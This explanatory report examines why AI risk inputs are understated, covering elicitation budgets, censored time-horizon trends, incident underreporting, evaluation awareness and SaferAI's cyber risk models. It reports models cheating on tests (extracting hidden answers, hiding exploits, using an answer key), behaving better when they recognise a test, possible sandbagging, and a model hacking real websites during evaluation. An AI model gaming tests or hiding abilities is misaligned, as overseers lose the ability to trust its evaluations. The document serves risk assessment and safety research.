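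| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | × 1.11 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | × 1.71 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | × 1.19 |
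| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | × 1.27 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | × 1.40 |

The gains in the first two rows varied widely, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those tests by about 25%, according to AISI. On HealthBench, the usual budget is tiny, but a budget 600 times larger still added almost nothing. An analyst therefore can't apply a standard correction for a low budget. AISI suspects that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit.

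### Refusals and too few attempts

A model that refuses a dangerous request normally gets the same mark as one that tries and fails. If it could solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses half of them at random, it scores 30%, even though someone who bypassed its safety training would get 60%.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, want companies to test each model both with and without its safeguards. Testing without safeguards gives a closer estimate of what the model can do for someone who gets past them, and testing with them shows how well they work. Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely reported both and that outside testers mostly had access only to the protected version. Models could also refuse requests in tests labelled as unprotected, as Llama 3.1 models did in cyber tests that Meta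 described as run "without guardrails". Access has since improved in at least one case. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received what it calls a "railfree" version as well as the final one.

Testing a model both with and without safeguards still gives only minimum scores. People keep finding new ways around safeguards, so attackers may be able to do more harm with the protected version than the test showed. The version without safeguards can still score too low because of a poor harness. A model might also underperform on purpose, and changing its refusals would not fix that.

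The simplest reason a test score shows only a minimum is that the model had too few attempts. If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, a single attempt will probably fail, but the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Attackers can often easily try again, and they can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions doubled the success rate when McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was right, and raised it by 39% when they did not. Their scoring gives credit if any submitted answer is correct. When they counted only the first or last answer, which they consider arguably closer to real use, success rates without feedback fell on most tests. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Counting the best of many attempts is reasonable when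 the user can test each answer, but it would exaggerate how useful the model is to a patient who can't tell which answer is best.

### What ten failures prove

Suppose a model fails a task in 10 out of 10 independent runs. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of 10 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 26%

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. With *n* failures and no successes, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. If every run fails, METR's six runs per task leave a limit of 39%, and the five runs that McFadyen and colleagues made under each condition leave 45%. It takes 299 failures in a row to bring the limit down to 1%.

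In the invented fraud example, the developer's limit of $10 million corresponds to a 10% chance of success per attempt. If each test run stood for one real attempt, 10 failures in a row would still be compatible with a 26% chance of success and $26 million of expected harm. The developer would need 29 to show that the chance is below 10%.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which is often untrue when the runs are spread across several tasks. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model fails each of 20 tasks five times and the 100 failures are independent, the limit is 3%. But if the outcome depends entirely on the task, there are only 20 independent observations, and the limit for new tasks of the same kind is 14%.

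More runs can't make up for a missing tool. A model without a tool it needs will fail all of a thousand runs, and the formula will give an upper limit of 0.3% on its success rate. That limit is correct for this model with this harness, but it doesn't apply to someone who has the tool. It also doesn't apply to other models, even older ones, since AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set.

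### When the tasks are too easy

Even with perfect elicitation, a test can show only a minimum for a model's ability if the tasks are too easy. METR needs a model to fail some long tasks to find the task length at which its success rate falls. Without those failures, METR can't tell a model with a 20-hour time horizon from one with a 200-hour time horizon.

In early 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was 2.4 times the lower bound, while the upper bound was 5.5 times the estimate. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks, so the data constrained the lower bound on its ability better than the upper bound. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a minimum, "at least 16 hours". When it added the model to its chart in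 May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

AISI ran into the same limit in cybersecurity, where the longest task in its set took a human 12 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded at the longest tasks almost every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens, so the upper error bars on AISI's estimates were very wide. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, its 14-hour horizon at 50 million tokens is extrapolated beyond the longest task in the set.

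GPT-5.6 Sol raised a further difficulty, because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
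| Leave out these attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure probably gives too low a figure, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores OpenAI had shared with it.

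For some risks, the cheating itself is relevant evidence. Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about a task's secret tests. A cyber risk assessment should include this behavior, even though it isn't the software work METR wanted to measure.

The 16-hour limit applies to METR's earlier set of tasks. The November study by Kinniment and colleagues includes longer tasks, which are the obvious remedy. Abilities relevant to AI research are also "getting harder to measure", in the words of the study's title.

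### Trend lines through censored values

Treating a minimum as an exact value causes further errors. Suppose five models come out four months apart, with true horizons of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours, but the test can't measure anything above 16. The last value is censored, but the analyst enters it as exactly 16.

On a logarithmic scale with base 2, the true horizons are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the line through them rises by 1 per interval, which is one doubling every four months. The analyst has 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4. Numbering the models −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 makes the least-squares slope easy to calculate:

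slope = (−2×1 − 1×2 + 0×3 + 1×4 + 2×4) / (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) = 8/10 = 0.8

The doubling time now appears to be 4/0.8, or 5 months. A year after the fifth model, the true horizon would be 256 hours, while the analyst's line gives 111 hours.

If two more models come out and the analyst again enters 16 for each, the slope falls to 0.5 and the apparent doubling time rises to 8 months. Progress appears to slow only because the test can no longer measure it.

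Leaving out the censored value happens to give the right slope here, because the other four points lie exactly on the line. Real measurements scatter around the line, so near the limit, models whose horizons were overestimated would drop out while those whose horizons were underestimated would stay in. The slope would still tend to be too low.

Censored-data methods keep the value but use only what it shows. For an exact measurement, the method asks how probable that value is under a proposed trend line. For a censored measurement, it asks how probable it is that the value lies anywhere above the limit. If *a* and *b* are the line's intercept and slope, σ is the typical scatter around it and *L* is the limit on the log scale, a censored model released at time *x* contributes

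P(true value > *L*) = 1 − Φ((*L* − *a* − *bx*) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The method multiplies the probabilities for all the models and picks the line with the highest product. In the example, a line with slope 1 passes through the four exact points and predicts 5 for the last model. Since 5 is above the limit of 4, the censored value fits it well. The line with slope 0.8 misses most of the exact points and gains almost nothing in return.

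This removes the bias but can't recover the missing measurement. A true horizon of 32 hours and one of 3,000 would both appear as "above 16", so if growth sped up after the fourth model, the method would not detect it. The more values are censored, the more the result depends on the assumed shape of the trend and the scatter.

The same idea applies to attempts that run out of tokens. If a model has not solved a task by 2.5 million tokens, the attempt shows only that the model would have needed more tokens, or might never have solved it. AISI estimates its cyber horizons with a fit that treats success rates as censored by the token limit.

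### How much elicitation is enough

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests of a model's behaviour can establish lower bounds on its abilities but never upper bounds. A model that has always failed at a task might still succeed after further training, with a new harness or when used in another way, and they see no principled way to tell whether testers have found the most it can do.

Barnett and Thiergart set a more attainable standard for misuse. Testers need to find more of what a model can do than attackers could, but not everything. They have some advantages, such as access to models without safety training and the option of training a model specifically for a dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a state, and that testers would lose their advantage if the model's weights leaked. Google DeepMind similarly aims to reach the level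 that a motivated bad actor could. The standard doesn't work for an AI system that pursues harmful goals on its own, because the system might use abilities that no human had managed to bring out.

Some evidence suggests that extra compute does not keep revealing new abilities indefinitely. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that returns to extra tokens diminish and that performance eventually levels off for the models of every period studied. AISI plans to use this to look for "minimum informative budgets", at which extra compute no longer lets a model complete harder tasks. A failure at such a budget is much stronger evidence that the model lacks an ability than a failure while scores are still rising with compute. But a plateau applies only to the set-up that produced it. With the Standard harness, moving Astra from the second-highest reasoning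 effort to the highest added only 3.4 points on ARC-AGI-3, which could look like the start of a plateau, but changing the harness added 36 points.

Others object that strong elicitation exaggerates what AI does in practice, in line with Naam's criticism of METR's trend. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that a system which completes 16-hour tasks half the time is very useful to a researcher who checks the results and discards the failures, but disastrous for a company that sends its output straight to customers. By this account, autonomous commercial use needs 95% to 99.9% reliability.

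This is a good objection to using such scores to forecast sales or job losses. It is a weaker objection to using them to assess misuse, because many attackers, like the researcher, can throw away failed attempts. It is somewhat stronger where a failure would expose the attacker or use up scarce materials.

Cost also limits what attackers will do. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 attempts at each of three budgets. At $2 per attempt, one succeeds, for $200 per success. At $10, 20 succeed, for $50 per success. At $60, 24 succeed, for $250 per success. A criminal group seeking profit would probably choose the $10 budget, while a state that wanted one particular target might pay for the $60 budget. As tokens get cheaper, more attackers can afford the larger budget, so a realistic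 test budget also goes out of date.

AISI therefore uses elicitation experiments to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. A risk model can do the same by giving each group its own chance of success. In the fraud example, suppose that 190 of the 200 groups use a model in the ordinary way and succeed 5% of the time, while 10 have an excellent harness and succeed 30% of the time. Expected harm is then $6.25 million a year. Applying the 5% rate to all 200 groups would give $5 million, which is somewhat too low, and applying the 30% rate would give $30 million, which is far too high.

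The best score still matters, because a harness is software and the 10 groups could sell or leak it. Once 40 of the 200 groups have it, expected harm reaches the developer's $10 million limit, even though the model has not changed.

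## Inputs understated at the source

Some incident counts are too low because victims do not report incidents, and some test scores are too low because the model recognised the test. Newer data will not fix the counts, nor will longer tasks fix the scores.

### How an incident reaches a database

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor are two large public collections of AI incidents. Volunteers send news articles to the database, and human editors decide what counts as an incident. The monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news reports. In mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents and the monitor held 9,218.

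*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass to get into an AI incident database. Someone must detect the harm, realise that AI was involved, make a record that survives, and get it to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit its definition. The pass rates multiply, so if 70% of incidents pass each filter, only 0.7⁶, or 12%, pass all six. If 80% pass each filter, 26% pass all six.

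Some kinds of harm reach incident databases far more easily than others. A shocking answer from an American chatbot may go viral, and the company may issue a statement. But if a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people from certain postcodes, there may be no single victim with the means to complain and no journalist who notices. The databases also depend on few contributors. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), the top seven names in the AI Incident Database's list of submitters, one of which is "Anonymous", accounted for more than 70% of its incidents.

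Reporting laws still leave gaps in the public record of AI incidents. The EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to authorities, but the authorities have no duty to publish them. The California and New York laws cover only a handful of developers and the most serious incidents.

A developer can also fail to notice an incident in its own tests. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic's models hacked real websites three times during an evaluation, and that the company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old runs.

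### Correcting for missing reports

If an analyst knows what share of incidents people report, the correction is simple:

true count = reported count / share reported

Forty reports imply 80 incidents if 50% of incidents are reported, and 400 if 10% are. The estimate depends almost entirely on that percentage, and nobody has a good figure for AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues state only that the databases capture a fraction of all AI harms.

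Mengesha and colleagues come closest to quantifying underreporting in the case of fraud. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud in the United States complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints organisation. In 2025 the FBI received about 62,000 complaints about "pig butchering", a cryptocurrency investment scam that it associates with AI-generated media. Mengesha and colleagues multiply that figure by 20 to get about 1.24 million victims.

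That factor could be too high. The average complaint involved a loss of roughly $117,000, and people who lose that much are probably more likely to complain than the typical fraud victim. It could also be too low, because the 4.8% covers complaints to any government body and the FBI receives only some of them.

A bigger uncertainty is how many of these scams used AI. Only about 4,400 of the year's 73,000 investment fraud complaints mentioned it. Multiplying those 4,400 by 20 gives 88,000 victims, a fourteenth of the 1.24 million estimate, which assumes that every pig-butchering scam used AI. But 88,000 is probably too low, because many victims cannot tell whether a scammer used AI.

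Two years can be compared without knowing what share of incidents is reported, as long as that share stays the same. If growing press interest doubles the share from 10% to 20% and reports rise from 40 to 60, the true count has fallen from 400 to 300.

Databases can also overcount. The OECD's monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of an incident may create a second entry. It also includes news in which nobody was harmed, such as OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), which covers a company's publication of its own risk ratings. If 10% of incidents are reported and 10 of the 40 reports are duplicates, the corrected count is 300, not 400. Mengesha and colleagues still consider the databases a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported.

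Their case study of chatbots and self-harm shows how unstable the counts are. They asked a language model to estimate, from the AI Incident Database, how often chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The estimate was 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all the increase came from two entries that summarised broad patterns, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

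Mengesha and colleagues then used OpenAI's usage figures to estimate directly how many such conversations, in which a chatbot responded badly, took place in the United States. They got 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Dividing the database count by these figures would not give a reporting share, because most of the database's individual cases are suicides or other actual harm. The direct estimate also allows for growing use. Conversations in which users sought this kind of support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a bad response fell from about 60% to 33%. These figures rest on the assumption that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's.

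### Attacks that fail

Under-reporting can make some risk factors too low and others, such as the success rate of attacks, too high. Attackers do not announce that they use AI, and companies rarely publicise attacks that failed. In the telecoms company Verizon's breach data, 87% of recorded incidents at large financial firms ended in a breach one year, and 96% the next. Mengesha and colleagues think these high rates mostly reflect which incidents firms report, since firms can deal with failed attacks internally.

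In the invented fraud example, criminals make 2,000 attempts a year and 100 succeed. If a register contains all 100 successes but only 10 of the failures, it shows 110 attempts instead of 2,000 and a success rate of 91% instead of 5%. Multiplying the register's two figures still gives the correct 100 successes. But if the analyst combines the register's success rate with the 2,000 attempts from a better source, the risk model produces about 1,800 successes. Correcting one input for missing reports can therefore make the estimate worse if its error had been cancelling out an error in the other input.

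### Scenarios left out

A risk total can be too low even if every figure in it is right, because it usually covers only a few scenarios. Expected harm from a scenario can't be negative, so adding one either raises the total or leaves it unchanged. Suppose the developer in the fraud example also models extortion and estimates its expected harm at $1.5 million a year. With $8 million from fraud, the total is $9.5 million, just under the $10 million limit. Including any omitted attack type with expected harm above $0.5 million a year would put the total over the limit.

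Jackson and colleagues' workshop warned that such totals may be only lower bounds. This holds if the included estimates are not too high and don't count the same damage twice. Jackson and colleagues consider the totals useful for comparing precautions but less suitable for showing that a system is below a limit. There is no agreed test for when a list of scenarios is long enough.

Comparing a list of risks with what happened later gives a rough idea of what the list leaves out. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for the risks that companies disclose to American investors, matching 1,901 AI incidents with the company's filings before and after each one. For half of the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before nor after. The filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws,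 but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on. Even when a mention of any AI harm counted as a match, 26% of incidents had no match.

The companies may still have complied with the law, which requires them to disclose only risks that matter to investors. The share of harm that was missing could be more or less than half, because some incidents do far more damage than others. The comparison also covers only incidents recorded in a database, so it can't reveal scenarios that nobody has noticed.

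Anthropic has documented that its February 2026 Risk Report omitted the platforms where contractors rate its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons were not running on those platforms. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

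Anthropic still had the transcripts in this case, so it could investigate how much the omission mattered. A Claude model flagged 1,197 of them as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of those, and most of the others came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use. This finding depends on the model having flagged the right transcripts. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but it now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it does not know about.

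The August report deliberately leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models. thezvi finds this odd but understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own. A reader who takes the report's ratings as a measure of all risk from Anthropic's models would overlook the risk from cyberattacks.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can itself cause its test scores to understate its abilities. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models records of tests and of real sessions and asking which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real session. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored 76% to 89%. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

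A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested during one. Testers can count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning, but this gives only a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic looked for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity and found them in about 26% of problems from a well-known programming test, 16% of a test of destructive coding and under 1% of real conversations.

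Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Upstox reports that Anthropic found a "moderate effect" on Claude Opus 4.6, which generally complied better with safety expectations when it suspected it was being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, altered a model's reasoning about its situation. Covert behaviour became more common when they suppressed that reasoning and rarer when they added thoughts about being tested. This is good evidence that awareness of being tested causes part of the difference in behaviour.

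Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example in which a model schemes in 5% of test runs, below the safety limit of 10%. If recognising the test lowers scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%. Repeating the test would not reveal this difference. They also prove that an average over test-like and realistic conditions can't reveal it, since a model that misbehaves half the time under both conditions has the same average as one that always misbehaves under one and never under the other. Testers have to run the same tasks under both conditions and compare the results, which is impossible if a task exists only as a test.

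So far this evidence is mostly about behaviour. For capability tests the worry is sandbagging, for which there is much less evidence. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report treats sandbagging as something models could do, either because a human told them to or by their own choice. The article mentions no case in which a model deliberately hid a dangerous ability.

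Even the possibility makes a failed test less reassuring. Return to the model with an even chance of having some ability, which it would demonstrate 90% of the time under good elicitation. One failure lowers that chance to 9%. Now suppose that, if the model has the ability, there is a 20% chance that it always hides it. It then passes a single test with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and after one failure the chance that it has the ability is

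(0.5 × 0.28) / (0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1) = 22%

More failures eventually rule out an honest model with the ability, but not one that always hides it, so the chance that the model has the ability never falls below 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. The 20% is invented, and no one has measured the real value.

Recognising a test can also raise a model's score. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. An analyst who assumed that models always underperform when they recognise a test would adjust that score upward, when it should be adjusted downward.

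Researchers disagree about how much this weakens Anthropic's safety case. METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and agreed with much of it, but thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the assessment of the model's alignment. METR also noted some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. The August report argues that current models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. thezvi thinks this is probably true for now but objects that the evidence comes from tests, which a model with such abilities might recognise. Anthropic plans to keep monitoring models in real use as separate evidence.

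### Who gains from a low or a high figure

A developer that tests its own model benefits from a low result, because it can release the model sooner and with fewer precautions. That motive alone doesn't show that any particular figure is too low, or how much an analyst should correct it.

Anthropic had a Claude model with access to internal documents review a draft of its August report. The review called the part it covered largely faithful, but found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticised the complete redaction of an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. The Next Web also reports that the company changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons from AI that can "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers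 significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The suspicion that it changed the wording to avoid crossing the old threshold is unproven.

Outsiders can check only part of such reports. METR (2026) noted that the February report's section on automated AI research relied substantially on non-public evidence. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can demand an outside review of the reports, had not asked for one by August.

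Some evidence also suggests that self-interest doesn't fully explain the understated inputs. Anthropic itself disclosed the gap in its filters, and it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" even though it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating.

Companies have little reason to report incidents either. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) attributes under-reporting in critical infrastructure partly to voluntary participation. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies disclosed fewer than 2% of the matched incidents in their own filings. That figure can't serve as the reporting share in the correction formula, because victims and journalists report incidents too.

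Other organisations gain from high figures. People from civil society groups told Mengesha and colleagues that evidence of rising harm would make their advocacy more persuasive. Security companies also benefit, because they sell protection. One industry compilation gives a 1,300% rise in deepfake fraud attempts at contact centres in a year. There is no proof that this figure is inflated, but it can't be used in a risk model without the starting number, because it could mean a rise from 1 attempt to 14 or from 1,000 to 14,000.

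Fear of lawsuits can also lead companies to report too many risks. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that after the American securities regulator issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to disclose cyber risks whether or not they were much exposed, and the disclosures became less predictive of later breaches. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, but part of that rise may reflect legal caution rather than greater risk.

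## How input errors change a risk estimate

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt a certain attack 5 times a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The four-factor formula gives

100 × 5 × 0.02 × $1 million = $10 million a year

If the developer's limit is $50 million, the system looks safe by a wide margin. If any one factor is twice as high as the analyst thinks, the true figure is $20 million and the decision doesn't change. If all four are twice as high, the true figure is $160 million, more than three times the limit.

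All four inputs can be too low at the same time if the analyst inferred them from one old capability score. A more capable model could attract more groups, let each group make more attempts, make each attempt more likely to succeed and bring richer victims within reach.

A case from early 2025 shows how one AI tool can affect several factors at once. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) relays Anthropic's account of a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in one month, demanding up to $500,000. The agent broke into networks, stole data and wrote the ransom notes. Without it, the criminal probably would not have been a capable attacker, and it also let them attack many victims in a short time. A single case can't show how large these effects are on average.

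### Why shared errors multiply

Errors in multiplied factors are easiest to combine on a logarithmic scale, where they add. If four factors are each half their true value, the estimate is four doublings too low, so the true risk is 2⁴, or 16, times the estimate.

Independent errors would partly cancel, but a shared source makes this less likely. If each of *n* errors has a typical size (standard deviation) of σ on the log scale, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the typical error in the total is

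σ × √(*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ))

When a risk estimate is the product of four factors that are each typically off by one doubling, its typical error depends on how correlated their errors are. The estimate is typically off by 2 doublings (a factor of 4) if the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), about 3.2 doublings (a factor of about 9) if they are half correlated (ρ = 0.5), and 4 doublings (a factor of 16) if they always move together (ρ = 1).

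Doubling all four factors is an extreme case, because some may hardly depend on the model's ability. Suppose the true ability is twice what the score shows, and that this doubles the chance of success, raises the numbers of groups and attempts by 41% each, and leaves the harm per success unchanged. The risk is then 2 × 1.41 × 1.41 × 1, or 4 times the estimate, which is $40 million and still under the limit. But errors smaller than a doubling can also matter. If each factor is 50% higher than the analyst thinks, the total is $50.6 million.

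### Errors within the chance of success

An attacker often has to complete several steps, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each one. With five steps, the overall chance is about 2% (0.46⁵) if each step has a 46% chance, and about 8% (0.6⁵) if each has a 60% chance. An expert could easily mistake 60% for 46%, but the difference raises expected harm in the example from $10 million to $39 million. If there are also 50% more groups than the analyst thought, expected harm rises to $58 million.

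This effect is limited because a probability can't exceed 100%. If an attack has five steps and each has a 90% chance of success, the overall chance is already 59%, so even perfect attackers would succeed only 1.7 times as often. Underestimating the chance of success at each step therefore matters most for attacks that now usually fail. The number of groups, the number of attempts and the harm per success have no such limit.

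Multiplying averages can also underestimate the result when steps are linked, as it does when the number of groups and their chance of success are linked. Suppose an attack has five steps, and half of the groups are skilled and succeed at each step 72% of the time, while the other half succeed 20% of the time. The average is 46% per step, which suggests an overall chance of 2%. But the skilled groups complete all five steps 19% of the time and the others almost never do, so the true average is nearly 10%. Murray and colleagues give attackers' skill as an example of a cause shared by several steps. A risk model could represent it as a separate variable, but they left such refinements out of their cyber models for simplicity. Instead, they ask experts for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. In the example, an expert who followed that instruction would give a higher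 figure for the later steps, because most of the groups that got that far would be skilled.

### SaferAI's nine cyber risk models

In December 2025, SaferAI published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the most detailed attempt so far to calculate AI risk in this way. Its nine scenarios each combine a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. They range from an amateur who sends fake invoices to a leading state that steals weapons designs. In two pairs of scenarios, one on ransomware attacks against companies and the other on sabotage of electricity networks, the main difference is whether the target is small or large. SaferAI included these pairs to see whether AI lets attackers move up to larger victims.

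SaferAI first estimates what each factor would be without AI. It divides attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. In the scenario of a ransomware attack on a small company, the main steps and their baseline chances of success are getting into the network (60%), running malicious code (50%), gaining higher privileges (70%), spreading to other machines (65%), encrypting the data (80%) and getting paid (about 30%). Multiplying these gives an overall chance of about 3.3%. If AI raised each of them by 10 percentage points, the overall chance would be 9.1%, almost three times as high.

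The baseline number of attackers is also a product. SaferAI starts with about 700 affiliates, criminals who use other groups' ransomware for part of the ransom. It assumes that 200 of them are groups of about ten people, that 40% of those groups attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both encrypt and steal data, and that 29% of the rest get in through a software flaw. That leaves about 10 groups. SaferAI gets the low end of its range, 1 group, by using low values for the first three shares, and the high end, 40 groups, by using high values for them.

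Before rounding, the high end is 35 times the low end, because SaferAI sets all the shares low for the low end and all of them high for the high end. If the shares varied independently over the same ranges, the ratio would be only about 9. The wider range gives some protection against errors that all point the same way, at least within this factor.

The figure of 700 affiliates could be an undercount. SaferAI estimates that there are about 80 ransomware operators but attributes all 700 affiliates to eight of them. If the other 72 had just 10 affiliates each, the total would roughly double, and so would expected harm. The count could also be too high, since some affiliates may work for several operators.

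SaferAI settled on 200 attempts per group per year. It estimated that a group of ten people could manage about 150, while historical data suggested about 350. The extortionist with the AI agent hit 17 organisations in a month, a pace of about 200 a year for one person. Anthropic presumably reported that case because it was unusual, and it involved a different kind of attack, but it suggests that a limit based on human working time may not hold for attackers with AI.

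### From test scores to risk

SaferAI uses two benchmarks, or standard test sets, as risk indicators and links each risk factor that depends on AI to one of them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes Cybench as a set of 40 exercises from hacking competitions and BountyBench as 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people, so SaferAI has to use results from technical tasks even for phishing.

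SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They made estimates only for the scenario of ransomware against a small company, which has ten factors. Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each factor at each of five levels of AI ability. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their reasons online and revised their estimates. For the other scenarios, SaferAI had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, make the estimates in the roles of five different experts. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

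To combine the estimates, SaferAI fits a probability distribution to each one and, in each random draw, takes all the values from the same expert. This preserves the link between an expert's high estimates for different factors, which mixing the experts' answers at random would lose.

Sampling from one expert at a time does not protect against a wrong test score. SaferAI's software can accept a range of possible scores, but the published results treat one level on each benchmark as certain. The ranges around those results therefore reflect how much the experts' estimates vary, but not the possibility that the score was out of date. The common source is still visible in the model, and changing the score changes all the factors that depend on it.

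### Setting the "state of the art" level

SaferAI calculated the risk at two levels of AI ability: the state of the art in October 2025, and "saturation", where an AI system can reliably solve practically every task in both benchmarks. SaferAI had to make several assumptions to derive the first level from real models' test scores. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* explains them in an appendix.

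Cybench ranks its tasks by how long the fastest human team needed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of 37 tasks, or about 20. The full set had 42 tasks by then, and SaferAI assumed that the model would have failed the five it had not attempted. SaferAI then treated the model as able to solve the 20 easiest tasks, the hardest of which took the fastest team 45 minutes.

The experts had not made estimates for every task, though, so SaferAI rounded down to the nearest task that had them. For the simulated experts, this was the 19th-easiest task (43 minutes), but for the human experts, who had considered only five Cybench tasks, it was the 11th (11 minutes). The next task the human experts had considered was the 24th, so their estimates for the state of the art may describe a noticeably weaker model than the simulated experts' do. The lower level is partly justified, because the experts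 were told to imagine a model that solves the task almost every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 99% of the tasks that took less than 21 minutes but only half of those that took 21 to 90 minutes.

BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so SaferAI used a language model to help rank 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. The best result it knew of was from OpenAI's Codex CLI with the o3 model, which had solved tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. These ranks add up to 113. SaferAI then counted up from the easiest task for as long as the total of the ranks stayed at or below 113. Ranks 1 to 14 add up to 105 and ranks 1 to 15 add up to 120, so it treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks.

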